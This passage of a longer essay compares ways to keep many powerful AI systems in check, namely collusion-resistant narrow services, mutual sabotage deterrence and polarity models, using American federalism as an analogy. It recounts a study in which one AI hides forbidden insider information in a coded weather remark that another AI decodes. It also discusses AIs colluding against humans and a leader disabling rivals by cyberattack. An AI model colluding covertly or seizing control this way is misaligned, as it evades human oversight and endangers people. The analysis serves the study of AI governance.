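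A kernel has no goals, so it isn't an agent by List's conditions, but it has a kind of supremacy because every program runs under it and the processor blocks instructions that would bypass it. A society of AI systems has no equivalent of that processor. Foresight answers that each system will be a small player among many, with an interest in upholding the framework that lets it call on the others, and that their joint activity will keep each of them in check. The framework is therefore more like Bostrom's moral code, which followers enforce on one another, than like a kernel.

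Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton only if it produces coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour for the world as a whole. A rule that all dealings must be voluntary would not do that. It would forbid conquest but let AI systems outgrow one another, and nobody could tax the fastest growers. The chapter recommends "a system that never has to come to an agreement about any one thing". So the framework is a rule rather than an agency, at least while nobody breaks it. To stop a serious attempt at conquest, the other systems would have to recognise it, agree that it broke the rule and combine their forces, so they would need something like the guardians' charter for that one matter.

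The rule could also be wrong. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, asked in a 2022 reply to the book what counts as a voluntary interaction. Every AI gives off waste heat, and a large enough AI population would produce enough to restrict biological life on Earth, even if no AI attacked anyone. He imagines that the systems might say "tough luck", or decide that human safety required moving everybody's mind into a computer. If the rule doesn't treat heat as an intrusion, the systems could obey it perfectly and still cause this harm. Because every member follows the same rule, a bad definition would affect them all at once.

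People could try to correct the definition later. The chapter describes both fixed simple rules and frameworks that increasingly intelligent agents would continuously renegotiate. These ideas are compatible only if some procedure determines when a change has passed, and whoever runs that procedure holds some of the power that the framework was supposed to give to no one.

Enforcement depends on how strength is distributed. With a thousand equally strong systems, a rule-breaker is outnumbered 999 to 1. But if one system has 40 per cent of the world's strength and the others can bring only half of theirs to a common defence, they muster 30 per cent and lose. Foresight acknowledges that the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can collapse if one entity grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), which proposes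 balancing AI systems against people, states and enterprises as a fourth kind of power in society, sets a similar condition. It notes that checks and balances presuppose a governance structure capable of distributing power. The Foresight framework needs rough equality at the start and has no body responsible for preserving it.

The systems might also collude. The chapter describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had negative inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but was free to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers found the remark cryptic, but a second AI decoded it and changed its investment advice.

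### Narrow services and their critics

The engineer Eric Drexler has given more attention to preventing collusion. In the 1980s he suggested that AI systems could control each other, much as institutions do. His 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services" describes advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services with limited tasks, rather than one general agent. Developing new services would itself be a service. People could then have superhuman help with almost anything without building a system that had its own plans for the world.

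McCluskey quotes the report's main strategies against collusion. In general terms, they are:

- Several different systems compete to propose answers.
- Varied critics examine each answer, and any one of them can expose a deception.
- The proposers and critics have independent or opposed objectives.
- Each system is a fixed version without memory, so every decision is a single move with no history.
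- Each system receives only the information that its task requires, and usually learns little about its general circumstances.

The lack of memory matters because much collusion depends on exchanging favours. A critic may approve a bad design today because it expects the designer to return the favour later. If the critic forgets the exchange, it can't claim the favour or punish a designer that doesn't return it. But a designer could still promise the critic a reward within the design itself, as in Yudkowsky's example of the designer and the checker. The last strategy helps there, because a critic that knows little about the world outside its task will find it harder to judge whether such a promise is worth anything.

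Guardians A, B and C could hardly work this way. They have to watch one another for years, remember past conduct and understand the political situation, which requires the memory and knowledge that Drexler wants to withhold. His strategies suit the advisers that a guardian or a government consults. If C received a proposal to shut down a laboratory, it could ask a dozen narrow critics that had no information about the federation to assess the evidence.

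AI services would not by themselves make the world a singleton, because people would still make the decisions, and their conflicts would remain. The approach also works only if developers restrain themselves. McCluskey doesn't consider the burden of these strategies prohibitive, but he doubts that a typical software developer would accept it without widespread concern about collusion. In 2022 he thought the approach fitted the AI of the time, but he called it reckless to treat it as the default outcome. He estimated a 50 per cent chance that Drexler's ideas would give people enough time to use superintelligent advice to find something more stable.

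Drexler's later work points to a further difficulty. It describes AI systems that exchange neural representations directly, without first reducing a complicated concept to a word. McCluskey expects such methods to help AI systems cooperate. They could also make a conversation between a proposer and a critic much harder for people to follow.

### Checks among the machines and none for people

Even a perfect balance among AI systems might not protect humans. McCluskey, who takes this worry from Yudkowsky, points out that the systems might scrupulously respect each other, with working checks and balances between them, and still treat humans the way an unchecked government treats people it has little need for.

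McCluskey illustrates the gap with cats. Cats are good at getting people to feed them, pet them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to spay cats, through social pressure and organised veterinary practice, and cats can't influence that process because they can't cooperate at the same level. People can do this without any one of them defeating the others. He also cites the Amish, who keep their communities small and have given up professional leaders. They are thriving in North America but could not keep their culture going in Europe, so a group that coordinates less than its neighbours can survive, though precariously.

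Among the three guardians, A's power to block B protects humanity only when A and B disagree about something humans care about. If all three favour turning farmland into data centres, their vetoes won't protect farmers. Outside supervision might not protect them either. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines six requirements for an institution that governs people, including accountability, the possibility of correction and limits on its scope. These act as fairly independent checks on a central bank or a constitutional court, but they begin to weaken together when the authority is superintelligent, because they all depend on people's ability to understand and oversee what it is doing.

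Greater numbers help less than one might hope. McCluskey imagines that people build an enormous number of AI systems whose goals approximate human values, each with its own random mistakes. If the mistakes were uncorrelated and the systems had equal bargaining power, he would expect their consensus to match what humans want. He considers it wildly optimistic to assume that the mistakes would be mostly uncorrelated. The usual formula for the error of an average shows how much this matters. If a single system's error has a typical size of 1, and the correlation between any two systems' errors is ρ, the average of n systems has an error of about

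√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

A hundred systems reduce the error to a tenth of a single system's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to about half if the correlation is 0.25. At that correlation, adding more systems can't reduce the error below half, and three systems already reduce it to about 0.71. The value of a large population therefore depends on how often separately built systems fail together, which people can measure.

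McCluskey expects the truth to lie somewhere between Foresight and Yudkowsky, but can't tell which is closer. He agrees with Foresight that institutions such as property rights are clearly valuable, though incomplete as an answer, and he doubts that AI systems at roughly human level would be very good at merging their goals. But he also agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems will probably cooperate more with each other than with people. He thinks both sides imagine AI as too human. Yudkowsky may be wrong that powerful AI needs human-like agency, and Foresight may be wrong that a single AI ruler would repeat the failures of Soviet planning, since a company that unites its staff behind profit by giving them shares often plans their work less closely as a result.

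This last point weakens one argument for having many systems. A singleton could contain competing models of the world and competing strategies while pursuing a single goal, but none of its members could have a reason to object to that goal.

### Deterrence without an agreement

Foresight also warns that if one side seems about to build an AI that could take over the world, its rivals have a reason to attack first. Even if such an AI is impossible, they have this reason as long as they believe it is possible. The book proposes keeping a takeover from ever looking plausible.

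In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that rivals could use the same incentive to keep the peace. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

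On this reasoning, a state that alone had superintelligence might disarm every other state, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals could not rely on its promises not to disarm them or on its ability to keep control, so they would try to stop it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that they could probably succeed, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too big and too hot to hide easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and hostile states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

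A state might begin sabotage by covertly degrading a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. The minimal form of this arrangement needs no treaty, though Hendrycks and Khoja recommend adding agreed inspections and talks about which activities would provoke an attack. Their main candidate for such an activity is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people.

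Under this kind of deterrence, any one state may act without the others' consent, which reverses the guardians' unanimity rule. Suppose each guardian independently recognises a dangerous project 80 per cent of the time and mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time, and that every attack works.

| | All three must consent | Any one may act |
|---|---|---|
| They stop a dangerous project | 51% | 99% |
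| They attack a harmless project | 0.01% | 14% |

Under the charter, one corrupted member can block a rescue. Deterrence avoids this weakness, so it is far better at making sure that somebody responds. But it is also far more likely to produce an attack by mistake, because one member reacting to a perceived threat can start a fight. Between nuclear powers, such a mistake could start a war.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

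Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument for MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. They also doubt that sabotage would be as dependable or as easy to trace as nuclear retaliation. MAIM depends on states reliably observing one another's progress, which Jason Ross Arnold argues they can't do in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

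According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a red line around fully autonomous AI research would come very late, because such research might move too fast for anyone to respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but to get them, states would have to threaten to punish violations they couldn't yet detect. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give rivals months or years to act, and that a threat can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that threshold lies.

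A more basic problem is that sabotage may not stop AI development. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. In tabletop exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing, though more slowly.

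A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why delay may not be enough. A state that is considering a nuclear first strike compares the prize, V, with the risks. It should attack only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of trying. If I is 1, D is 1,000 and π is 0.1, the prize has to exceed 9,010. The threat of retaliation does almost all the work. In a race to build advanced AI, the paper argues, no comparable second strike exists. A state that holds back doesn't make a global catastrophe less likely, since its rival may cause one anyway, so even a very large D gives it no reason to wait.

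One can adapt the formula to MAIM by supposing that rivals sabotage nine projects in ten, and that a state whose project fails loses only its investment. Then D is 0, π is still 0.1, and the prize only needs to exceed 10. A state that expected to dominate the world, or to escape being dominated, would take that risk. To deter it, rivals would have to add a real punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the formula and regards such threats as much more dangerous. It acknowledges that cautious leaders might refuse a bet they would probably lose, even if the prize justified it on average.

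Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the assumptions of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM prevents a rival from succeeding instead of avenging an attack. It may also be useful against a state that races regardless, since that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These benefits are reasonable, but they would slow a race without preventing it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify.

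They also argue that many of the dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives this some support, predicting that a race would increase the chance of a crisis over Taiwan turning into a war. But a policy of sabotage could make the dangers worse. The political scientist Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM turns first strikes into a policy. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

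Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own systems hard to destroy by dispersing, concealing and defending them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to remain vulnerable. A federation of guardians also has to choose between resilience and vulnerability. If C can survive an attack by A and B, they can't destroy it on a false charge, but they also can't disarm it if it has gone wrong. Mazarr's case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment of decisive danger. If he is wrong, resilience protects the leader's project as well as everyone else's.

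### What deterrence leaves undone

States that threaten one another's AI projects do not form a singleton. No agency stands above them, each decides for itself when to attack, and none can be sure of surviving a challenge. Even if one could describe their shared hostility to bids for dominance as a code they all enforce, the code would cover only such bids, and they might disagree about how to apply it in every actual case.

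This avoids the risk that one bad decision at the top binds everyone, but it gives up joint protection. Suppose that A, B and C have no charter and merely deter each other, and a laboratory is about to release an engineered virus. Stopping the release would bring each guardian a benefit of 10, but would place a burden of 12 on whichever one did it. If they shared the burden equally, each would bear 4 and gain 6 overall. A guardian acting alone would lose 2 overall, so each waits for the others. If the laboratory is on territory that C protects, A has a further reason to stay away, since C may mistake the rescue for the start of an attack. For threats like this, Hendrycks and colleagues supplement deterrence with measures to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, but those measures require cooperation, which deterrence can work without.

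Deterrence may also shape the AI systems themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state in such a standoff needs AI that strongly favours its own side and polices its rivals, and that this could encourage the AI to seek power. It also predicts that deterrence will be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Although deterrence has no central machine that can break, all its members rely on large AI projects being visible. If a breakthrough let a state build dangerous AI on a small, easily hidden set of chips, every rival's threat would lose its force at the same time.

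A multi-sovereign version, proposed in 2026, is meant to restore some joint protection. Member states would place most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few remote sites run by an international body. The body would supervise development there and could cut off members that broke the rules. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the computers off, and states with suitable weapons would remain able to destroy the sites if the body became a threat.

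With ten equal members, three could shut the system down. Anyone trying to protect a dangerous project would have to control eight members, leaving only two to object. But three hostile members could also halt a useful project. This rule suits dangers that end when the power goes off. It would not stop a virus that had already escaped, because members would have to start a joint response, and the rule only lets them shut things down.

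| | Fixed rules | Narrow services | Plain deterrence | Multi-sovereign version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one agency deciding at the top? | No | No | No | Partly, for advanced AI |
| Can it defeat any challenge? | Only while no member is too strong | No | Not reliably | No, since members keep the means to destroy it |
| Does it control its domain? | It only forbids force | No | It only discourages bids for dominance | It controls most advanced computing |
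| Which single fault would defeat the whole? | A badly drawn rule | A flaw that all the critics share | A way to hide AI projects | A flaw in the AI that all members use |

The arrangement in the last column comes closest to a singleton and concentrates the most risk in one place. If every member uses AI developed at the same sites, an undetected fault in that AI will reach them all. Off switches help only if someone notices the fault while people can still use them.

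### Whether a balance would last

All these proposals depend on no participant getting too far ahead. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) calls a future with one ruling AI "monotheism" and a future with many "polytheism", and asks what would determine which one we get. In his analysis, the first AI that wants to rule needs to turn its head start into an overwhelming advantage before the others catch up.

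Much depends on how the length of the head start compares with the time it takes an AI to double its capability. If everyone improves at the same steady exponential rate, a leader that is L months ahead, with a doubling time of T months, is stronger than the next system by a factor of

2^(L/T).

A leader with a three-month lead is twice as strong as its nearest rival if strength doubles every three months, and about 90 times as strong if it doubles every two weeks. Millidge notes that training a new model usually takes three to six months, which would allow few rounds of improvement in a close race. He also sees circumstantial evidence that returns to further effort diminish, though AI systems might find quicker ways to learn that don't require training a successor.

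Millidge expects weaker AI systems to form coalitions against whichever is ahead, based on his experience of strategy games. If strength simply adds up, two rivals can together match a leader that is no more than one doubling time ahead, because it is at most twice as strong as each of them. He concludes that without very fast self-improvement or a sudden decisive advantage, the likely outcome is a fairly stable group of several powerful AI systems. This outcome is not necessarily peaceful, since players in the games usually end up in two large alliances that fight indefinitely.

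Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less confident that such a balance would form. They call the question of how many superintelligences will shape the future the "polarity problem", and their simplest model compares three lengths of time: the leader's preparation of an attack, the follower's preparation of a defence, and the follower's lag behind the leader. The leader wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time.

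A single winner is almost certain if the lag averages 60 days and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence about 3. The chance drops to about 0.3 per cent if the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30, with a defence still taking 3. There is a provisional case that defences will take longer to prepare than attacks, at least when both sides have invested little, because an attacker needs to find one weakness and a defender has to find nearly all of them. Lags may also be longer than attack times. Either condition is enough for the leader to win.

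The two analyses seem to disagree mainly about how long an attack would take. A lead of a few months is decisive if the leader can disable every rival's computers in a weekend, but it matters little if the leader needs years to turn it into control. Millidge thinks a cyberattack is the most obvious quick route and suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at it. His coalitions would not help if they formed after the attack. Both analyses imply that close competition favours a balance, but Millidge observes that defences that stop a misaligned AI from taking over would also stop an aligned one from removing its misaligned competitors.

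A stable balance could still go badly for people. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a tenth of superintelligences share humanity's values and might protect people, who might gain further influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. But Millidge worries that competition will gradually favour systems that spend nothing on human welfare. Suppose the aligned tenth spend some of their resources on people and so grow by 9 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 10 per cent. After a century the aligned systems would have about 4 per cent of the total, and after five centuries about 0.1 per cent. The balance of power among the AI systems might hold throughout. Bostrom thought only a singleton could stop this kind of decline.

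The systems may not want to remain in a stalemate either. Unlike players of a strategy game, who can gain only at each other's expense, real AI systems could all gain by ending a wasteful standoff. Millidge suggests that the obvious solution would be to divide the universe in proportion to each system's power on Earth. The systems would then need to settle who enforces this coordinating agreement and whether humans have any say in its terms.

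## The American federal union and the dispute over divided sovereignty

Any agreement among powerful AI systems needs someone to decide when a member has broken it. Political theorists have long argued about whether whoever decides must have supreme authority, or sovereignty, over everyone else. From 1787, Americans tried to divide sovereignty between the union and its member states, and they disagreed about whether they had succeeded until the Civil War settled the question.

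### Why Bodin and Hobbes thought nobody could share it

The French jurist Jean Bodin, in *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth* (1576), argued that a prince, a nobility and a people cannot all be sovereign at once. For him, the first mark of sovereignty is the power to make laws that bind everyone else, and if all three make the laws, nobody is left to be bound. He then considered a constitution that seems to avoid this problem by dividing the powers. The people appoint officials, control spending and grant pardons. The nobles make laws, levy taxes and decide on war. A supreme magistrate receives everyone's homage and hears final appeals. Bodin answered that the lawmakers could forbid taxes or oaths of homage without their consent, while the magistrate could forbid everyone to obey anyone but himself. Only "an appeal to arms" would then show which was supreme.

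When a mixed government seemed to last, Bodin looked for a hidden sovereign. Ancient writers had described Rome as a blend of monarchy, aristocracy and democracy, but he classed it as a democracy. The consuls, its supposed monarchs, could not make law or spend public money, and the Senate's decisions had no force unless the people confirmed them or the people's tribunes agreed. By the same method, he classed Venice as an aristocracy, because its doge and senate held their powers on trust from a council of nobles.

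Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument just after the English Civil War in *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that when one assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a second assembly, there are three factions and no government. He compared the result to a man with two other men growing out of his sides. He also argued that if a church declares what is sin and a king declares what is law, their subjects have two masters, unless one is really subordinate to the other, in which case there is only one sovereign.

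Hobbes also thought that a sovereign could not be subject to its own laws, because somebody would then have to judge whether it had broken them and punish it if it had. That judge would be a new sovereign, who would need a further judge, and so on.

The three guardians face this regress when one of them is accused of breaking the charter. If A and B may decide whether C is guilty, they are C's sovereign, and since any pair has this power over the third, sovereignty shifts with every alliance. If a fourth system such as Consensus-1 decides, it is the sovereign, and nobody judges it. Hobbes would probably say that A, B and C are either three separate powers temporarily at peace or a single power divided only in name.

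The argument against divided sovereignty combines a claim about what sovereignty means with a prediction about what happens to governments that divide it. *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* (Bartelson 2011) traces the first claim to geometry, which Bodin and Hobbes both admired. A French writer said in 1632 that sovereignty was no more divisible than a point. Defining sovereignty as indivisible doesn't show that a government with divided powers will collapse. *From Six Books of the Commonwealth*, a modern edition of extracts from Bodin's main work, calls his conclusion "erroneous". The prediction needs evidence from governments that have tried dividing sovereignty.

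### Madison's mixture

The American states first tried an agreement much like the guardians' charter. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, every amendment needed approval from all thirteen state legislatures. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, proposals in 1781 and 1783 to give Congress income from import duties both failed because the states did not agree unanimously. If each state independently backs a sensible amendment with probability 0.8, all thirteen agree only about one time in eighteen, whereas at least ten agree about three times in four.

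The convention of 1787 replaced the unanimity rule for amendments with one that requires three quarters of the states, and it broke the old rule to do so. Its new Constitution would take effect among the first nine states to ratify it, whatever the other four did. A rule that nobody can change legally may therefore be less secure than it looks, because the members can abandon the whole agreement.

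Opponents of the Constitution complained that the convention had turned a confederacy of sovereign states into a single national government. James Madison replied in *The Federalist 39* (1788) that the Constitution was "neither a national nor a federal constitution; but a composition of both". In his usage, a federal arrangement treats the states as separate sovereign bodies, and a national one treats the people as a single body. He applied five tests that also apply to the AI guardians.

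| Test | The Constitution of 1787 | The guardians' charter |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded it? | Each state, bound only by its own ratification: federal | Each guardian's builder separately: federal |
| Where do its powers come from? | The people in the House, the states in the Senate: mixed | Three equal members: federal |
| On whom does it act? | Mostly on individual citizens: national | On laboratories and people directly: national |
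| How far do its powers extend? | To listed subjects only: federal | To catastrophes only: federal |
| Who can amend it? | More than a majority, but fewer than all: mixed | All three together: federal |

By these tests, the charter is more federal than the Constitution, and it is national only in that it acts directly on people. That exception matters because a union that can only send orders to its members has to fight a member that refuses, while guardians that can close a laboratory themselves don't need the cooperation of the laboratory's government.

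Madison answered Bodin directly in the fourth test. He wrote that in a union formed for particular purposes, the general and local governments each hold an independent portion of the supremacy, and neither is subject to the other within its own sphere. But he expected them to disagree about where the spheres met. He thought that without a tribunal to settle these disputes, the states would resort to "an appeal to the sword", and that only the general government could safely establish one. He argued that this did not make the general government supreme, because the tribunal would follow the Constitution's rules and take the usual precautions to be impartial.

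Hobbes had predicted that divided powers would destroy one another. Madison argued otherwise in number 51 of *The Federalist*, the essays that he, Hamilton and Jay published to win support for ratifying the Constitution. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the officials of each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, and that the state and federal governments also restrain each other. Foresight's book recommends the same scheme of mutual obstruction for AI. The scheme depends on officials wanting to keep the powers of their own office. In the American version, both levels of government also derive their authority from the people, whom Bodin could have called the hidden sovereign. Americans then had to decide whether "the people" meant one people or the separate peoples of the states.

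### An order of mutual restraint

In *The Philadelphian system*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (1995) argues that a political order need not have either a single ruler or a set of rival powers. His example is the American union up to 1861, which lacked a full state's monopoly of legitimate violence, but whose members had too little autonomy to form a system of independent states. He calls this structure "negarchy". As Takashi Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of Deudney's later book, *Bounding Power*, anarchy is the absence of authoritative order, and hierarchy is order through subordination. In a negarchy, order comes mainly from restraints that the members place on one another.

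Vetoes are one such restraint. Deudney quotes the South Carolina politician John C. Calhoun as writing that the power of acting makes the government, while the power of preventing action makes the constitution. A balance of power was another restraint. Congress often admitted free states and slave states in pairs so that neither group would dominate the Senate. When Minnesota and Oregon both joined as free states, in 1858 and 1859, the South's position looked irrecoverable unless the country expanded into the Caribbean. The balance failed without anyone having to break a rule, and a balance among federated AI systems could fail the same way if some members grew faster or new members joined.

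Negarchy seems to fall between the two kinds of world that Bostrom contrasts, one with a singleton and one with many independent agencies at the top. If the early union had covered the whole Earth, its members would not have been independent, since Congress alone could declare war and regulate trade between them. But the union couldn't have been sure of surviving a challenge from a group of members, and a singleton must be able to survive such a challenge.

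This is compatible with Bostrom's division, because Deudney sorts by how power is arranged and Bostrom by whether a world can solve its coordination problems. For seventy years the union kept its members from fighting one another or putting tariffs on each other's goods, so it behaved like a singleton on those matters, but it never reached a decision on slavery that all its members would obey. A negarchy can therefore be close to a singleton on one question and far from it on another, and it can lose its unity without any change to its written rules.

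Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, argues that Deudney's model is too weak for a world with nuclear weapons. A world government without a monopoly on them could not make a nuclear state obey, and sooner or later the two would fight or the government would collapse. As Craig reports it, Deudney replies that a world state with that monopoly could turn on its own people, with nobody left to stop it. He adds that a world union would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the military machinery that makes ordinary states dangerous. The guardians' builders face the same choice when they decide whether C should keep the means to resist A and B.

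### Nullification, 1832–33

The first serious test of Madison's tribunal concerned import duties. High tariffs in 1828 and 1832 protected Northern manufacturers, while South Carolina's planters sold cotton abroad and bought imported goods. Calhoun, then vice president, argued anonymously in 1828 that a state could suspend a federal law within its borders if it judged the law unconstitutional. The law would stay suspended unless three quarters of the states amended the Constitution to grant the disputed power. He objected to Madison's tribunal, arguing that two governments have not really divided power if one of them alone judges where the boundary lies.

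Madison, who was still alive, rejected the doctrine. With 24 states in the union, 18 would have to agree to overrule a nullifying state, so any seven could impose their reading of the Constitution on the other 17. Calhoun's rule would work even worse in a federation of three guardians. Three quarters of three is 2.25, so all three would have to agree to overrule an objection by one of them, and a guardian accused of breaking the charter could always acquit itself.

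In November 1832, a South Carolina convention passed an ordinance declaring both tariffs void in the state from February 1833. The convention also barred appeals to the US Supreme Court in cases about the ordinance and threatened secession if the federal government used force. President Andrew Jackson replied that the union could not exist if a state could annul federal law. In March 1833, Congress authorised him to use the army to collect the duties and passed a compromise that would lower them gradually. South Carolina's convention repealed its ordinance and then nullified the act authorising force.

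Both sides could claim victory, since South Carolina had won lower tariffs and the president had won the power to coerce the state. Neither had conceded the other's right to judge, so the crisis did not settle who held final authority. It ended peacefully partly because no other state joined South Carolina, and partly because the two sides could compromise on a tariff rate. Two guardians who disagree about whether to destroy a laboratory may have no comparable compromise available.

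By then, as Deudney notes, the two main camps had given up Madison's mixture. Calhoun held that the peoples of the separate states had kept sovereignty. Daniel Webster, a senator from Massachusetts, and other nationalists said it belonged to a majority of the whole nation. Both camps had returned to Bodin's assumption that sovereignty must lie in one place.

### Secession and war

South Carolina seceded in December 1860, after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency on a promise to stop slavery from spreading. In its official declaration, the state treated the Constitution as a contract. It argued that if one party breaks a contract, the others are released from it, and that if the parties have named no arbiter, each must judge for itself whether a breach has occurred. The breach it alleged was mainly the Northern states' refusal to return people who had escaped from slavery.

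That complaint reversed the state's position of 1832, since the state now objected to other states obstructing federal law. Wisconsin's supreme court had in fact declared the federal fugitive slave law unconstitutional. When the US Supreme Court unanimously overruled it in 1859, Wisconsin's legislature called the ruling void. People on both sides of the slavery question accepted the US Supreme Court's authority as final judge only when it ruled for them.

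The outgoing president, James Buchanan, told Congress that no state had a right to secede, but that the federal government had no power to force one back. The guardians' charter could have the same gap if it forbade members to leave but did not specify what the others could do when one left anyway. Lincoln did use force, but the regular army had only about 16,000 men, so in April 1861, after Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter, he asked the states for 75,000 militia. Virginia, Arkansas, Tennessee and North Carolina refused and joined the Confederacy.

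The war killed more than 600,000 soldiers and ended as Bodin would have predicted, with force deciding who was supreme. It is weaker evidence for his general theory than it seems, because the union had lasted more than seventy years and its members went to war over slavery, which a country with one undivided sovereign might also have fought over. England, for example, had a civil war under a king. The divided structure supplied each side with a legal theory, a working government and armed men, which probably made a war easier to start and harder to put down.

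### *Texas v. White*

The Supreme Court gave its answer in 1869, in a dispute about bonds that the federal government had given Texas before the Civil War. The state's Confederate government had sold some of them to pay for supplies, and Texas's postwar government sued to get them back. It could bring the case directly to the Supreme Court only if Texas was a state, so the justices had to decide whether Texas had ever left the Union.

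In Texas v. White (1869), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Texas had not ceased to be a state when it seceded. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that the Constitution created "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States", so Texas's vote to secede had no legal effect. A state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states. Justice Robert Grier dissented, arguing that the Court should look at the facts, and that Texas, then under military rule, was plainly not functioning as a state.

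Chase relied partly on history, because the Articles of Confederation had already called the union perpetual. Secessionists claimed that sovereign states came first and created the union. Craig Green (2020) argues in *A Revolutionary History of American Statehood* that both this popular "states-first" account and its "union-first" rival are badly flawed. The order of events doesn't settle whether a state may leave in any case. Texas was an independent republic before it joined in 1845, and the Court still held that it couldn't leave on its own. Similarly, the guardians would exist before their charter, but that wouldn't by itself give C a right to withdraw.

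The Court declared secession illegal, but by making an exception for revolution it implicitly conceded that a successful revolt would have made its opinion irrelevant. It ruled four years after the Confederate armies surrendered, and Lincoln had appointed five of the eight justices, so the judgment confirmed a result that the war had already produced.

If we treat the union as the whole world, the four questions about a singleton have different answers before and after the war.

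| | Before 1861 | After 1869 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there one agency deciding at the top? | Only where members accept its decisions | Yes, on federal matters |
| Can it defeat any challenge? | Not reliably | It had just defeated the largest so far |
| Does it control its domain? | Partly, since states hold much of the armed force | Largely, though states keep many powers |
| Which single fault would defeat the whole? | A dispute over the agreement with no accepted judge | A federal government that goes wrong |

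### A sovereign behind the Constitution, or only a rule

While South Carolina was defying the tariff, the English legal philosopher John Austin tried to find a single sovereign in the American system. *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) defines law as the command of a sovereign, backed by a threat. It defines a sovereign as a definite person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. Congress, the president and the individual states all failed this test because each had legal limits. Austin concluded that the sovereign was the voters of all the states taken as one body, since they ultimately controlled amendments to the Constitution.

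Under his method, the sovereign among the guardians is A, B and C acting unanimously, because each is subject to the charter but all three together can change it. That body is inactive most of the time, and it ceases to exist whenever one guardian disagrees.

H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this approach reverses the order of explanation, because a sovereign's authority depends on rules. A new king's first order is law before anyone has formed a habit of obeying him, because people accept a rule about who succeeds to the throne. The problem is worse with an electorate, because Austin's theory then implies that most of society habitually obeys itself. Millions of people can decide something as an electorate only under rules about who may vote and how to count the votes. The electorate can't have created those rules by command, since it needs them to issue commands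 at all. Even the power to amend the Constitution has limits, because no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

Hart proposed that a legal order rests on a "rule of recognition", a shared rule that officials use to identify valid law. The rule exists because judges and other officials use it and criticise one another for departing from it, even if nobody commanded it. *America's Relation to World Order* (2018) similarly describes the United States as a state whose government cannot set the boundaries of its own authority, because the Constitution sets them.

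This offers a way out of Hobbes's regress, because the chain of judges can end in a practice that the officials share rather than in a supreme person. The final judge also does not need military power. The Supreme Court has no army, and its rulings bind because the people who do command armies usually accept them. The guardians could therefore refer accusations against C to a court of human judges without making that court their ruler.

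On Hart's view, the charter can be supreme over A, B and C without being an agent. It has no beliefs or goals and takes no action, so it fails all three of List's conditions. It therefore can't be the single decider that the narrow reading of Bostrom's definition requires. But on the broad reading, the charter and the guardians who follow it can still form a singleton together.

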